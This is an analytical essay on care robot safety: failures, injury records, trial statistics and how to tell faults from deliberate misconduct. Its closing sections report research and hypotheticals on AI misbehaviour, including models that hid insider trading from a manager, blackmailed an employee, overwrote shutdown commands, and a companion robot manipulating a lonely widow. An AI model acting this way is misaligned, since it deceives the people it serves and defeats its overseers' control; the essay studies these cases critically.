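In the trial by Luperto and colleagues, the robot's speech recognition ran on online services, so a poor connection caused long pauses in conversation. Two of the seven Spanish participants had worse problems. One left the trial because the system wasn't working, which the team later traced to the internet connection. The other stayed, but the robot could hardly move for almost the whole trial. The team excluded both from the results because they couldn't control the connection. That makes sense in a study of the robot itself, but it means the 73%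 visit completion rate is probably too high for homes with bad internet.

The team later made the robot check its connection and, if there was none, cancel visits and tell the user. Telling the user matters because a robot that can't send an alarm may look the same as one that can. A connection that works 99% of the time is still down for about 88 hours a year. A power cut can switch off the router and the lights together, so the robot may be offline just when someone is most likely to trip.

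A faulty software update could cause similar harm in many homes at once. The Hobbit team changed its software during the trials, mainly to reduce false detections of gestures and speech. As with a stricter alarm threshold, a recogniser that ignores more accidental movements may also ignore a real gesture for help. Suppose a company sends an update like this to 1,000 robots and it disables their fall alarms. If each user falls once every 200 days on average, about five people a day will fall without an alarm until the company corrects the mistake. *Expect the Unexpected* points out that worried customers could overwhelm a call centre during a serious failure, so families may not be able to reach the company either.

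The company behind a robot can also close. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was shutting down after a funding round failed. It made Moxie, a companion robot costing about $800 for children roughly between five and ten. Moxie's conversations depended on the company's online services, so parents learned that it would soon stop working even though nothing in it was broken. Some posted videos of their children crying at the news. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run Moxie from their own computer.

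When Moxie shut down, children mainly lost a companion, a loss that a child notices at once. A care robot might also provide medicine reminders or a link to an emergency contact. If those stop, a person with dementia may not notice. She may also not understand why a companion that used to greet her every morning has stopped talking.

People can become attached to a robot fairly quickly. One Hobbit user, who lived alone and had the robot for about three weeks, called it "like a treasure". A participant in Milan, whose trial ended during the COVID-19 lockdown, asked to keep her robot running, and the team maintained it remotely for two more months. A company that has run out of money may be unable to provide that support.

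## How often are people hurt, and from which causes?

Nobody knows how often care robots hurt people. No public register appears to count these injuries separately. Registers exist for medical devices, care equipment and AI in general, but each either covers a small part of the field or mixes robots with other things.

### What the registers contain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from medical devices and sorts them by device type. One type, powered exoskeletons, overlaps with care robots. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* describes these exoskeletons as prescription devices for people with paralysed or weakened legs. *PSUR Report*, a commercial tool that draws on FDA data, lists 12 injury reports, one recall and no reported deaths for these devices from July 2024 to June 2026.

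The two years before that had two injury reports. If reports had been equally likely in both periods, 14 reports would split 12 to 2 or more unevenly only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. But more people may have used exoskeletons, makers may have reported more diligently, or one clinic may have sent several reports at once. Without knowing how many people walked in exoskeletons, and for how long, we can't tell whether the machines became more dangerous.

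The causes are also unclear. According to Failure First, a weak source because it is a blog, FDA reports on one exoskeleton describe broken bones. Paralysed legs often have fragile bones, so a fracture could come from a motor that pushed too hard, a badly fitted frame, or an ordinary step. A report shows only that somebody connected the injury with the device, not that the device caused it.

FDA's data would also miss most companion robots and robots that fetch drinks, because makers don't usually sell these as medical devices.

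Japanese records come closer to covering care robots. A health ministry casebook, 厚生労働省's *福祉用具ヒヤリハット事例集2024* (2025), groups welfare equipment and care robots together as care devices, so the two are hard to separate. The Association for Technical Aids, which compiles the cases for the ministry, also publishes summaries. One of them, テクノエイド協会's *都道府県等を通じて、情報収集した事故及びヒヤリハット情報*, covers 456 accidents and near misses from April 2023 to March 2025, including 160 involving wheelchairs and 40 involving systems that monitor people who tend to wander.

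The summary highlights eight reports in which a monitoring system didn't detect someone getting out of bed, and the person nearly fell. It also highlights six in which somebody had forgotten to switch the system on, and staff were late to notice that a resident had wandered off. Forgetting to switch it on is a lapse in James Reason's sense. The missed detections look like performance limits, although a carer who put the sensor in the wrong place could have caused some of them. These reports are about as close as the public data come to counting software and human causes side by side, but 14 are far too few to give a ratio.

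AI incident databases rely heavily on news reports. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes a five-year-old girl who lost four teeth when a robot performing martial arts in a museum kicked her in the face. AI Incident Database's *Robotics deployers* lists a case in which a robot reportedly kicked a boy in the abdomen at a show in Xinjiang, and nobody has established why. An older entry in the same database, *Robot in Chinese Shopping Mall Fell off the Escalator, Knocking down Passengers*, involves a robot that guided shoppers.

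None of these was a care robot, but care robots aren't necessarily safer, since people film robots much more often at shows than in bedrooms. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* comes from a private register that accepts a news case only if two independent sites, or one document from a regulator or court, support it. This rule sensibly keeps out rumours, but an old man's fall at home will seldom meet it.

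### Two older people who went to hospital

In early 2026, two incidents involving humanoid robots, one in Macau and one in Chengdu, each sent an older person to hospital. Neither machine was a care robot, but the incidents show how little outsiders can learn about the cause even when a crowd is watching.

On the evening of 5 March, a woman in her seventies was using her phone on a street in Macau when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. Police told the news agency Lusa that she never touched the robot and was not injured, but felt ill and needed to go to hospital (RTP, *Mulher hospitalizada em Macau após incidente com robô humanoide*). She later went home. An AFP report, Daily Tribune's *Bot startles woman* (2026), describes a video in which she shouts at the robot while it waves its arms at her.

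The police account confirms that the woman was frightened, but the explanation comes from the tutoring centre that owned the robot. An employee told the police that he was testing the robot for future promotions. The person in charge said that it was following programmed instructions under remote supervision, and that it had simply waited behind the woman when she stopped on a narrow pavement. He thought its lights might have startled her when she turned round. The Indian Express (2026) reported the centre's explanation, citing the South China Morning Post.

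If he is right, the software may have done what its designers wanted and stopped for a person in the way. One could call that a specification gap, because nobody had decided how a robot should wait behind someone who doesn't know it is there. One could also blame the operator for testing it on a narrow pavement at night. The police asked him to be more aware of his surroundings, so they presumably thought he could have prevented it.

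The fullest account of the Chengdu incident on 3 February is *机械人成都商场表演酿意外 与老人相碰双双倒地* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site 星岛头条. A robot about 1.6 metres tall was walking and turning for an audience in a shopping mall, with no barrier between them. After about ten minutes, it left its planned path and moved towards the crowd. An older spectator in the front row tried to back away, but the people behind left no room. The robot and the spectator collided and both fell over. The spectator had soft-tissue bruising and left hospital the next day.

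Witnesses quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* agree that the spectator was trying to avoid the robot. Why the robot left its path is much less certain. The shop that put on the show said there was no program fault but also sent the robot away for inspection, so it seems to have ruled out a fault before the inspection was complete. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) says the robot malfunctioned, but that text is AI-generated, and the press accounts don't establish a malfunction either.

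Both statements could be true in a narrow sense, since a program without a defect can still lose track of the robot's position. An operator could also have sent a wrong command. Anyone counting causes from these sources would have to choose between the shop's statement and a label that a language model wrote. I would classify the cause as "unknown".

Accidents at other shows in China also had mixed causes. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026) describes one from March 2026 in Linyi, where a boy climbed over a safety cordon and a robot's leg hit him during a martial arts routine. The rental company said that the robot couldn't stop the routine once it had received the command. The boy's climb was an external factor, but a robot that keeps kicking when someone is in front of it also has insufficient software.

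### Older robots and ordinary beds

Surgical and factory robots have longer records. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) brings several of them together. One study covered 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the FDA collected between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, from more than 1.75 million procedures. That is roughly one reported death per 12,000 procedures, though people also die after operations for reasons unrelated to the robot.

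A Finnish study analysed 25 severe accidents with industrial robots or similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. Its findings about causes are more useful for care than its accident counts. Only about 20% of the accidents happened while the machine was running automatically without a disturbance, and many happened while someone was dealing with a problem. Often the robot moved unexpectedly, and inadequate safeguards were a significant cause. A carer who reaches under a stuck robot to free its wheel is in a similar position but lacks the factory worker's training.

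The numbers for household robots are much larger, but they are for failures rather than injuries. Honig, Bartal and colleagues (2024), in *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn*, classified 10,072 Amazon reviews of small, practical household robots. They sorted the failures into 12 types and three categories: technical, interaction and service. Customers often complained that a robot didn't finish its task or didn't hold up over time, and these complaints were associated with the largest drops in star ratings. Technical failures lowered ratings more than interaction or service failures did.

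That ranking may not apply to care robots. A buyer can tolerate a cleaning robot that is awkward to deal with as long as the floor is clean, but a resident who finds a care robot frightening may refuse its help altogether. Reviews also come only from people who choose to write them, and someone with dementia is unlikely to review a robot that missed a reminder.

Equipment without artificial intelligence can be deadly too. Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE) recorded 43 accidents involving older people and care beds from 2016 to 2025, in which 23 people died, according to a Jiji Press report in Arabic, *اليابان.. تحذير من حوادث أسِرّة الرعاية والكراسي المتحركة الكهربائية لكبار السن*. In 23 of the accidents, the person became stuck between the rails or in another gap, but it is unclear from the report whether these were the same 23 people who died. One woman in her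 eighties died in June 2022 when her neck became trapped between the rail and the mattress. A revised safety standard narrowed the gaps in 2009, but NITE still tells families to check when their bed was made.

The share of cases that end in death varies enormously between these records:

| Record | Period | Cases | Deaths | Share fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robots, US | 2000–2013 | 10,624 | 144 | 1% |
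| Powered exoskeletons, US | July 2024–June 2026 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Severe industrial robot accidents, Finland | 1989–2006 | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| Care beds, older people in Japan | 2016–2025 | 43 | 23 | 53% |
| Wheelchairs, older people in Japan | 2016–2025 | 59 | 34 | 58% |

These figures can't show whether robotic surgery is safer than lying in bed, because the two sets of records cover different kinds of events. Three-quarters of the surgical reports concern malfunctions, many of which presumably harmed nobody, while the Japanese records contain mostly serious accidents. In an earlier count, NITE's *見守って防ごう！高齢者の事故* (2023), 81 of 101 accidents with beds and powered wheelchairs caused death or serious injury. Bruises from bed rails are far more common than deaths from being trapped between them, so many minor accidents must be missing from the records.

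The records for beds and wheelchairs also don't include how many devices are in use or how long people use them, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. If older people in Japan used a million care beds (an invented figure), 23 deaths in ten years would be 2.3 deaths per million beds a year. The International Federation of Robotics lists 536 robots for care at home among 2024 sales. If each were as dangerous as a bed, they would cause one death about every 800 years, or one about every eight years if each were a hundred times as dangerous. Even at that higher rate, several years without a death would be unsurprising.

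### What an injury-free trial can show

Trials have the same problem. The Hobbit robots spent a total of 371 days in people's homes. If 371 robot-days pass without a serious injury, the best single estimate of the injury rate is zero, but much higher rates would also be consistent with that result.

To see how much higher, suppose that serious injuries happen independently at an average rate of *r* per robot-day. The probability of getting through *n* days without one is about e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

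e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 371 days, that gives 3/371, or about 0.008 serious injuries a day, which is three a year for every robot. This is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result, since even at that rate one trial in twenty of this length would end without a serious injury. No care home would accept a robot that injured people that often. The true rate is probably far lower, but the trial alone can't show that.

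Adding the Italian and Spanish trial still leaves a loose upper bound on the rate of serious injury. Its robots ran for 132 weeks, or 924 days, without colliding with anyone. If those days also passed without a serious injury, the total is 1,295 days and the bound falls to about 0.85 injuries per robot per year, or one every 14 months. Combining the trials also assumes that their robots were equally dangerous, although only Hobbit had an arm.

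Showing that a robot causes fewer than one serious injury per 1,000 years of use would take about 3,000 years of combined use with no serious injuries. New York's 900 ElliQ companion robots could reach that total in a little over three years if all of them stayed in use and someone recorded every injury. But ElliQ sits on a table, so the result would be weak evidence of how safe a robot that lifts people is.

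Harm by omission takes even more data to detect, because older people fall whether or not they have a robot. Suppose people fall once every 200 days, the invented rate used earlier, and those who rely on a robot's alarm become less careful and fall 10% more often. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 900 person-years with the robot and another 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need even more because falls tend to cluster in the same few people.

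### Why counts are too low and causes uncertain

Many accidents are never registered. Winfield and colleagues knew of only one accident with a shopping mall's security robot, which bruised a child's leg, and they knew because the national press had reported it. A former robot rental worker told 胡 he had heard of colleagues' robots bumping into children during shows. According to media reports that 胡 cites, the museum accident in which the girl lost her teeth happened in November 2025, but the OECD's entry dates from late August 2026.

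Even a thorough accident record can fail to show that a robot caused harm by not acting. 川口市 (Kawaguchi), a city near Tokyo, listed 1,056 accidents in care services in 2025, including 587 falls, 66 medication errors, 61 deaths and 173 accidents of unknown type. The categories describe what happened to the person, and none is for equipment. If a robot failed to report that a woman had got out of bed, and she fell and broke her hip, the city would record the accident as a fall.

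Makers are often the first to say what caused an accident, because they hold the robot's logs and know how to read them. They also have a reason to blame user error rather than a software defect. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for accidents they could only partly control. A carer who presses the wrong button on a confusing screen could easily be blamed in this way.

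Even in official records, the cause of an accident can remain unresolved for some time. The Japanese health ministry's list of serious accidents involving assistive equipment, *福祉用具に係る重大製品事故について*, includes a February 2021 accident in which the raised back section of a care bed suddenly dropped and injured a user in their eighties. The company recognised it as a serious product accident 37 days later. According to the entry, investigators were still looking into whether the bed or something else caused the accident.

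The causes of some accidents may never be known because the only witness died. Another summary from the Association for Technical Aids (テクノエイド協会), *厚生労働省、消費者庁、NITEが公開している介護機器に係る事故及びヒヤリハット情報*, includes 22 accidents with mobility scooters, 17 of them fatal. Many of the riders were alone when they fell or crashed, and the cause often remains unknown or under investigation. Accidents with care robots may also go unwitnessed, because many people who use them live alone.

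## How do these sources differ from deliberate misconduct?

A woman with cancer lives alone and takes a strong painkiller at 8 every evening, when her robot reminds her. One Tuesday the robot stays silent, and at midnight she wakes in pain. At least five different histories could explain the silence:

- The clocks changed at the weekend, and a bug made the program mark Tuesday's reminder as done.
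- The carer who set up the reminder forgot to tick the box for Tuesday.
- The robot gets its schedule from an online service, and the connection was down all evening.
- A visitor had stolen the tablets and silenced the reminder so that the woman wouldn't open the empty box.
- The woman had dozed off. The robot's software predicted that she would miss the dose, but its makers had also told it to protect her sleep, so it let her sleep on.

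Deliberate misconduct is harmful or forbidden behaviour that an agent knowingly chooses. The theft fits this definition, unlike the bug, the unticked box and the lost connection. The case of the robot that let her sleep is harder to classify.

| What happened | Who or what knew that she would miss the dose? | Aim | Concealment | After someone restores the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock bug | Nobody | None | None | It works until the clocks change again |
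| Unticked box | Nobody | To set the reminder correctly | None at first | It works |
| Lost connection | Nobody | None | None | It works while the connection holds |
| Theft | The thief | To hide the theft | Yes | The thief may silence it again |
| Robot protecting her sleep | The software predicted it | To let her sleep | Possible | The robot skips it whenever she is asleep |

Apparent concealment is weak evidence of deliberate misconduct. A carer who expects a fine may hide an honest mistake, and the clock bug leaves a false "reminder done" entry that looks just like a cover-up.

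Correcting the reminder and seeing what happens next is more informative. If a nurse ticks the box for Tuesday, that fixes the carer's error. If she moves the reminder to 9:00 and the woman is still asleep, the robot will skip it again because it is still pursuing the same goal. The thief would also find a way around the nurse's correction. Behaviour that adapts like this suggests that there is a goal behind it, but doesn't show that the goal is bad.

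Even the thief doesn't want the woman to be in pain. He wants the tablets, and he wants nobody to find out.

### Deliberate but not malicious

Engineers who study computer failures separate what a person decided to do from whether that person meant harm. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, classify faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault arises during development or use. Each viewpoint has two options, which would give 256 combinations (2⁸), but they consider only 31 of them likely. Three of the viewpoints apply only to faults that people cause:

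- Objective: a fault is malicious if someone introduced it to cause harm, and otherwise nonmalicious.
- Intent: a nonmalicious fault is deliberate if it comes from a bad decision, and nondeliberate if the person was unaware of the action that caused it.
- Capability: a nonmalicious fault is accidental, or it is due to incompetence if the person lacked the skill for the job.

Failing to act counts as well, so the unticked box is a fault in the same way as a wrong entry would be.

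"Deliberate" here means only that someone chose the action, even if they didn't know it was dangerous. The carer described earlier turned off a bed alert because she believed the robot would notice a fall on its rounds. James Reason would classify this as a mistake because her plan was wrong, whereas Avizienis and colleagues would classify it as a deliberate, nonmalicious fault, since they reserve "mistake" for unintended actions. Two investigators could therefore agree on what she did and still classify it differently.

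Deliberate faults that nobody meant as harm are also common during development. Avizienis and colleagues say these faults generally result from trade-offs made to keep a system fast, make it easier to use or save money. For example, the designers of the reminder robot might have left out a PIN because people with dementia forget PINs. That decision is considerate, but it also lets the thief silence the reminder with one tap.

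The lost connection, like other triggering conditions, could cause harm only because of a weakness in the robot, which had not kept a copy of the schedule. So even when the trigger is a malicious act or a storm, a well-meant design choice may be part of the explanation.

Avizienis and colleagues distinguish accidents from incompetence because some very harmful errors come from people who should never have had the job. Organisations can be incompetent too. Their example is a failed replacement for the American air traffic control system, which wasted $1.5 billion. If a care home gave the reminder's settings to an agency worker on her first night without showing her the menu, the unticked box might be due more to the home's incompetence than to hers. Avizienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court will often have to decide such questions.

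The scheme suits computers better than it suits care. They define a malicious fault as one meant to disrupt the system, access confidential information or alter the system improperly. The thief's act qualifies because he stopped the reminder, although he had nothing against the woman. But suppose a carer punishes a resident by parking a working robot across his doorway. The robot does what she tells it to, so there may be no fault in the system, even though her act is crueller than the thief's. Honig and Oron-Gilad's review would cover at least some such cases, because it counts deliberate violations, such as directing a robot into a wall, as human errors.

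The scheme also has no obvious place for a robot that is itself to blame. An engineer using it would treat the skipped reminder as a failure and look for the fault that caused it. She would probably find that fault in the makers' decision about how to weigh sleep against medicine, which was deliberate but not malicious.

### One changed line of code

Sometimes a person deliberately makes a robot cause harm, and this requires changing very little of its software. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a version of the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. Two humanoid robots stood in an arena with two buttons on the floor. One robot played a human who didn't know which button was correct, and the other played her assistant, which did know.

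About once a second, the assistant went through three steps:

1. It listed five things it could do: nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It inferred the player's goal from her direction of movement, and it assumed that she would follow any hint.
3. It scored each predicted outcome and carried out the best action, provided that the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

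The score for either robot depended on its final distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button (d = 0) scores about 0.08, and one that ends up 2 metres from it scores very close to 1. The three versions of the assistant differed only in whose score counted.

| Version | What it maximised | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The player's score | Waved and pointed to the correct button if she headed for the wrong one |
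| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever she did |
| Aggressive | Minus the player's score | Pointed to the wrong button if she headed for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing |

The aggressive version adapts to continue the harm, intervening when the player is about to win and standing still when she is about to lose. A bystander who saw only a losing round would see the robot fail to help, just as it would if its program had crashed.

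In this experiment, the intention came from the people who changed the line. All three versions made their predictions in the same way, and people decided what each would maximise. Vanderelst and Winfield similarly conclude that robots are tools and that humans are responsible for their behaviour.

But it is also easy to type a minus sign by accident. A tired programmer could have produced the aggressive assistant without wanting anyone to lose, and it would have behaved identically. If a robot works steadily against someone, that is good evidence that its software contains a harmful goal, but it doesn't prove that a person put the goal there on purpose. To prove intent, one would need to know who changed the line and what they thought it did.

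The experiment is weaker evidence about how well a robot could mislead a real person, because the player was a machine that followed the advice it was given. A person who had lost three times might stop listening. Vanderelst and Winfield also claim that the intelligence an ethical robot needs can always be turned to unethical use, which is far more than three demonstrations could establish. Their reasoning is plausible, though, because a robot has to know that a resident can't swallow thin liquids to protect her from them, and someone could use the same knowledge to hurt her.

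### Could a robot mistreat someone by choice?

The deliberate mistreatment that Cooney and colleagues warn of would need no such line of code. Besides violence or disruption that keeps the robot from finishing a crucial task on time, the risk factors they list include these:

- The robot has to make decisions for the person because nobody else can help.
- The robot has a model of emotion that allows it to feel threatened.
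- People around the robot tolerate mistreatment, for example because they think robots are cold and can't be held to account.

The emotional model is part of the robot, but the deadline, the missing colleague and the tolerant bystanders are external factors. Outside pressure is therefore harder to distinguish from deliberate mistreatment than it first appears.

Suppose a manager gives one robot two hours to help 40 residents with breakfast, or three minutes each. A woman with dementia eats slowly and pushes the spoon away. The robot predicts that she will go hungry, but it takes her plate and moves on because 25 people are still waiting. The manager's schedule and the robot's choice both caused this, and neither excuses the other. The time pressure doesn't make the robot's choice an accident, but it does affect the remedy. With ten minutes for each resident, the robot would probably leave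 the plate where it was, whereas a robot whose goal was to make her go hungry would take it anyway.

The conjecture is most convincing when it doesn't require robots to have feelings. Cooney and colleagues mention that time a robot spends with one old person is time it can't spend with another, and that keeping someone healthy can mean overruling many of their choices. Any system with several goals could face these conflicts. The example of a robot that lashes out because it feels threatened is less convincing, partly because the same paper lists imperturbability among the advantages of robots, which don't get irritated when someone keeps asking the same question. Designers would first have to give the robot something like fear, and they could choose not to.

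Cooney and colleagues also compare robots to human carers who became killers, such as Harold Shipman, who is estimated to have murdered more than 200 people, most of them elderly women. They suggest money, control and sadism as possible motives. The comparison adds little, because it gives no reason to expect a machine to have any of those motives.

### What would it take for a machine to intend harm?

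If the robot takes the plate knowing that the woman will go hungry, does it intend anything, or is "intend" just a convenient word for what it does?

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) argues for taking the question seriously and proposes three conditions for free will: an agent must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those states must make the difference to its actions. Judges rely on much the same conditions when they treat a premeditated crime differently from harm that a sleepwalker causes. Being made of mindless parts doesn't rule out free will in a machine, since people's cells are mindless too.

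List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether they help explain what it does. The faulty line of code fully explains the clock bug, so there is no need to mention beliefs or goals. The robot that skips the reminder whenever the woman is asleep, no matter what time the nurse sets it for, is easier to understand as trying to protect her sleep. List doesn't claim that any current AI system has free will.

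Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they wouldn't have acted had their action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this into a test. An agent intended an outcome if a different action would become at least as good for the agent were the outcome guaranteed under that action too.

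Suppose the robot gains 5 points if the woman's sleep is undisturbed and loses 2 if she misses her painkiller (invented figures).

| | Score if it skips the reminder | Score if it reminds her |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 |
| If she would sleep undisturbed either way | 3 | 5 |
| If she would miss the dose either way | 3 | −2 |

If her sleep were guaranteed either way, the robot would do better to remind her, so it intended to let her sleep. If she were going to miss the dose either way, it would still skip the reminder, so the missed dose was a side effect that it foresaw and accepted.

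The answer reverses if the tablets make the woman restless and the makers reward the robot only for keeping her calm. The robot then skips the reminder because doing so will make her miss the dose. If she were certain to miss it anyway, the robot would have no reason to skip the reminder, so it intends the missed dose as a means of keeping her calm. Ward and colleagues make the same point with a robot that fetches coffee. It intends every step needed to get the coffee, which may include resisting anyone who tries to switch it off.

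The test covers only what lawyers call direct intent. In another of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Under the test, he didn't intend to destroy the car. Some legal definitions also count near-certain side effects like this one as indirect intent. The difference matters in care because neglect is rarely aimed at anyone. If a carer leaves a man in a wet bed so that she can finish her break, his discomfort isn't her aim, so the test wouldn't count it as intended.

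Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by measuring blame separately from intention. Their degree of blame starts with how much more likely an action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have done, and then reduces it if the alternative was costly:

blame = (difference in probability) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. Suppose the woman misses her dose 90% of the time if the robot skips the reminder and 10% of the time if it reminds her, a difference of 0.8. If waking her has a cost of 2 units and N is 10, the degree of blame is 0.8 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.64. The result is less exact than it looks, since somebody has to choose N, but it does express the idea that someone can be largely to blame for something they never intended.

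The formula's result also depends on whose probabilities are used. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe for a heart patient because he was too lazy to read the warning. They would use the probability he should have had. The same reasoning would apply to a care home manager who never opened the robot's manual.

### Trying the test on a real model

Ward and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it that the user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help, because it changed its advice once help was certain.

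In another, less successful trial, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the subject of the text until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, naming it may have changed how the model balanced helpfulness and harmlessness.

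This difficulty would affect any attempt to use the test on a care robot that runs on a language model. To guarantee an outcome, the tester has to change the prompt, which can alter the answer for reasons unrelated to that outcome. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily alters what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A robot whose prompt mentions a strict ward sister may become strict without having formed any view about the resident.

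The behavioural version of the test also applies to very simple machines. A thermostat stops heating once the room is sure to stay warm, so by this standard it intends the room to be warm, though few people would blame it if the room got cold. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition could cover a very broad range of systems. They say it suits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent, and that it is unclear how closely language models resemble one.

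*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating these models as people, is more sceptical. It finds no strong evidence that the models have the intentions or agency that people attribute to them. It argues that a model's words may refer to things in the world without the model meaning anything by them.

For someone looking after the woman with cancer, these positions conflict less than they seem to. Ward's test is a reasonable way to predict what the robot will do after a nurse changes the reminder. It doesn't reliably show whether the robot deserves blame, but nobody has to settle that to get her the painkiller.

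### Four cases near the line

When a maker sells a robot with a known defect, the defect began as an innocent bug. Suppose its engineers discover the clock bug in January, and fixing it would delay the launch past the spring clock change. The company ships 10,000 robots anyway. If one user in 100 misses a dose that weekend, users miss 100 doses in total. The code is the same as it was before the engineers found the bug, but the company now knows what it will do.

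Avizienis and colleagues would presumably call this a deliberate, nonmalicious fault with an economic motive. But they say that people who introduce such faults don't realise at the time that their decision is a fault, and this maker knew. Under Ward's test, the maker didn't intend the missed doses, since it would have been just as willing to sell robots that worked.

When a company sells a robot with a known fault, what it tells customers seems to matter most. Chip makers routinely sell processors with known faults and publish lists of those faults. A robot maker that warned every buyer and told them to check the reminders on the affected weekend would be making a debatable trade-off. If it kept quiet to protect sales, it would be relying on its customers' ignorance and so would intend it. That is deliberate misconduct, even if the company hopes nobody gets hurt.

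Flattery for profit is harder to judge because the robot may discover it on its own. Ward and colleagues describe a program that recommends videos and earns a point whenever the user watches one. The user will watch either videos he likes or addictive ones, so recommending either kind earns the same score, and nothing in the program's goal favours the kind that is good for him. A companion robot whose maker rewards it for hours of conversation would be in a similar position. It could keep a widow talking by being good company or by telling her that nobody else understands her.

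A robot rewarded for hours of conversation might flatter a woman until she grows distant from her friends. If that distance were only a side effect of the flattery, the robot wouldn't intend it. But if the robot had learned that she talks for longer on days without visitors, and so told her that her daughter was too busy to come, it would intend her loneliness as a means to more conversation. Whether the maker acted deliberately depends on when it found out. If it chose the reward without thinking about loneliness, it left a gap in the specification. If it read the logs, saw what the robot was saying about the daughter and still left the reward unchanged, it would be making a deliberate choice.

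The exact definition of intention also matters in the video example. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with a video running, which gives the program its highest score. According to Ward and colleagues, the Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner definition would then imply that the program intends him to watch only when he is asleep, which it can't bring about. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes outcomes that the agent can't influence. Without that condition, one could say a companion robot intended a widow's bereavement because bereaved people talk more.

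When users corrupt a learning system, the bad intention can be entirely outside the machine. Cooney and colleagues give the chatbot Tay as an example. People who deliberately feed such a system abuse are acting maliciously and exploiting a weakness that the developers left open. Cooney and colleagues' other example, Norman, is different because its creators intentionally trained it to see horrible events in inkblots.

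A care robot could cause harm without anyone intending it. Suppose it learns from people's reactions, and a man with dementia shouts whenever it suggests a wash. After a few weeks it stops suggesting one, and he develops sore skin. He only wanted to be left alone, the robot did what its training rewarded, and the developers never considered people who dislike washing. The cause is insufficient software, although the result looks like deliberate neglect.

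A comforting lie may be deliberate and still not be misconduct. The robot in the earlier example might tell the widow with dementia that her dead husband will be home soon to stop her from going out to look for him. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a three-part definition of deception: the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener has a false belief, and the speaker doesn't share that belief. If the robot's records include the husband's death and it spoke in order to keep her indoors, it arguably meets all three conditions. If a language model produced "soon" because such conversations usually go that way, she has the same false belief, but it is doubtful whether anyone deceived her.

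*AI Deception* (2025) avoids the question of intention by defining deception only by its effects. Under this definition, a system deceives if its signals cause a false belief and lead the listener to act in a way that benefits the system. If its makers reward a robot for keeping residents calm, it would benefit from lying to the widow and so would be deceiving her. Without that reward, the same sentence might not count as deception.

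These definitions don't cover whether a lie is wrong. Cooney and colleagues class an untrue promise of a family visit as a possible white lie, but they also say that a robot shouldn't hide the truth because people might stop trusting it. If the care home and the family have agreed that the robot may tell such lies out of kindness, they are responsible for the lies, which are hard to call misconduct. Kindness doesn't excuse another case that Cooney and colleagues mention, in which a robot tells a resident that she needs an expensive treatment in order to promote the company that sells it.

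### Language models that go against their instructions

Some recent experiments seem to show machines that meet every condition in the missed-dose table. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) reviews several of them. In one, a language model managing an imaginary share portfolio received an insider tip, traded on it and sometimes hid the reason from its manager. Its written reasoning included the remark that it couldn't admit to the insider trading. In others, a model blackmailed a fictional employee over an affair, and models overwrote a command that would have shut them down, even after being explicitly told not to.

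Summerfield and colleagues doubt that these results justify talk of scheming. They compare them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers collected impressive anecdotes but seldom checked for more ordinary explanations. Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Some of the AI experiments prompted the model deliberately. One told it to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered. A model that breaks a rule after such a prompt may be following its instructions.

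They criticize the quality of the evidence and say plainly that they don't dismiss the possibility. Their criticism dates from July 2025, and agents have become much more capable since then, so it isn't a good reason to feel reassured about the models a robot maker might use now.

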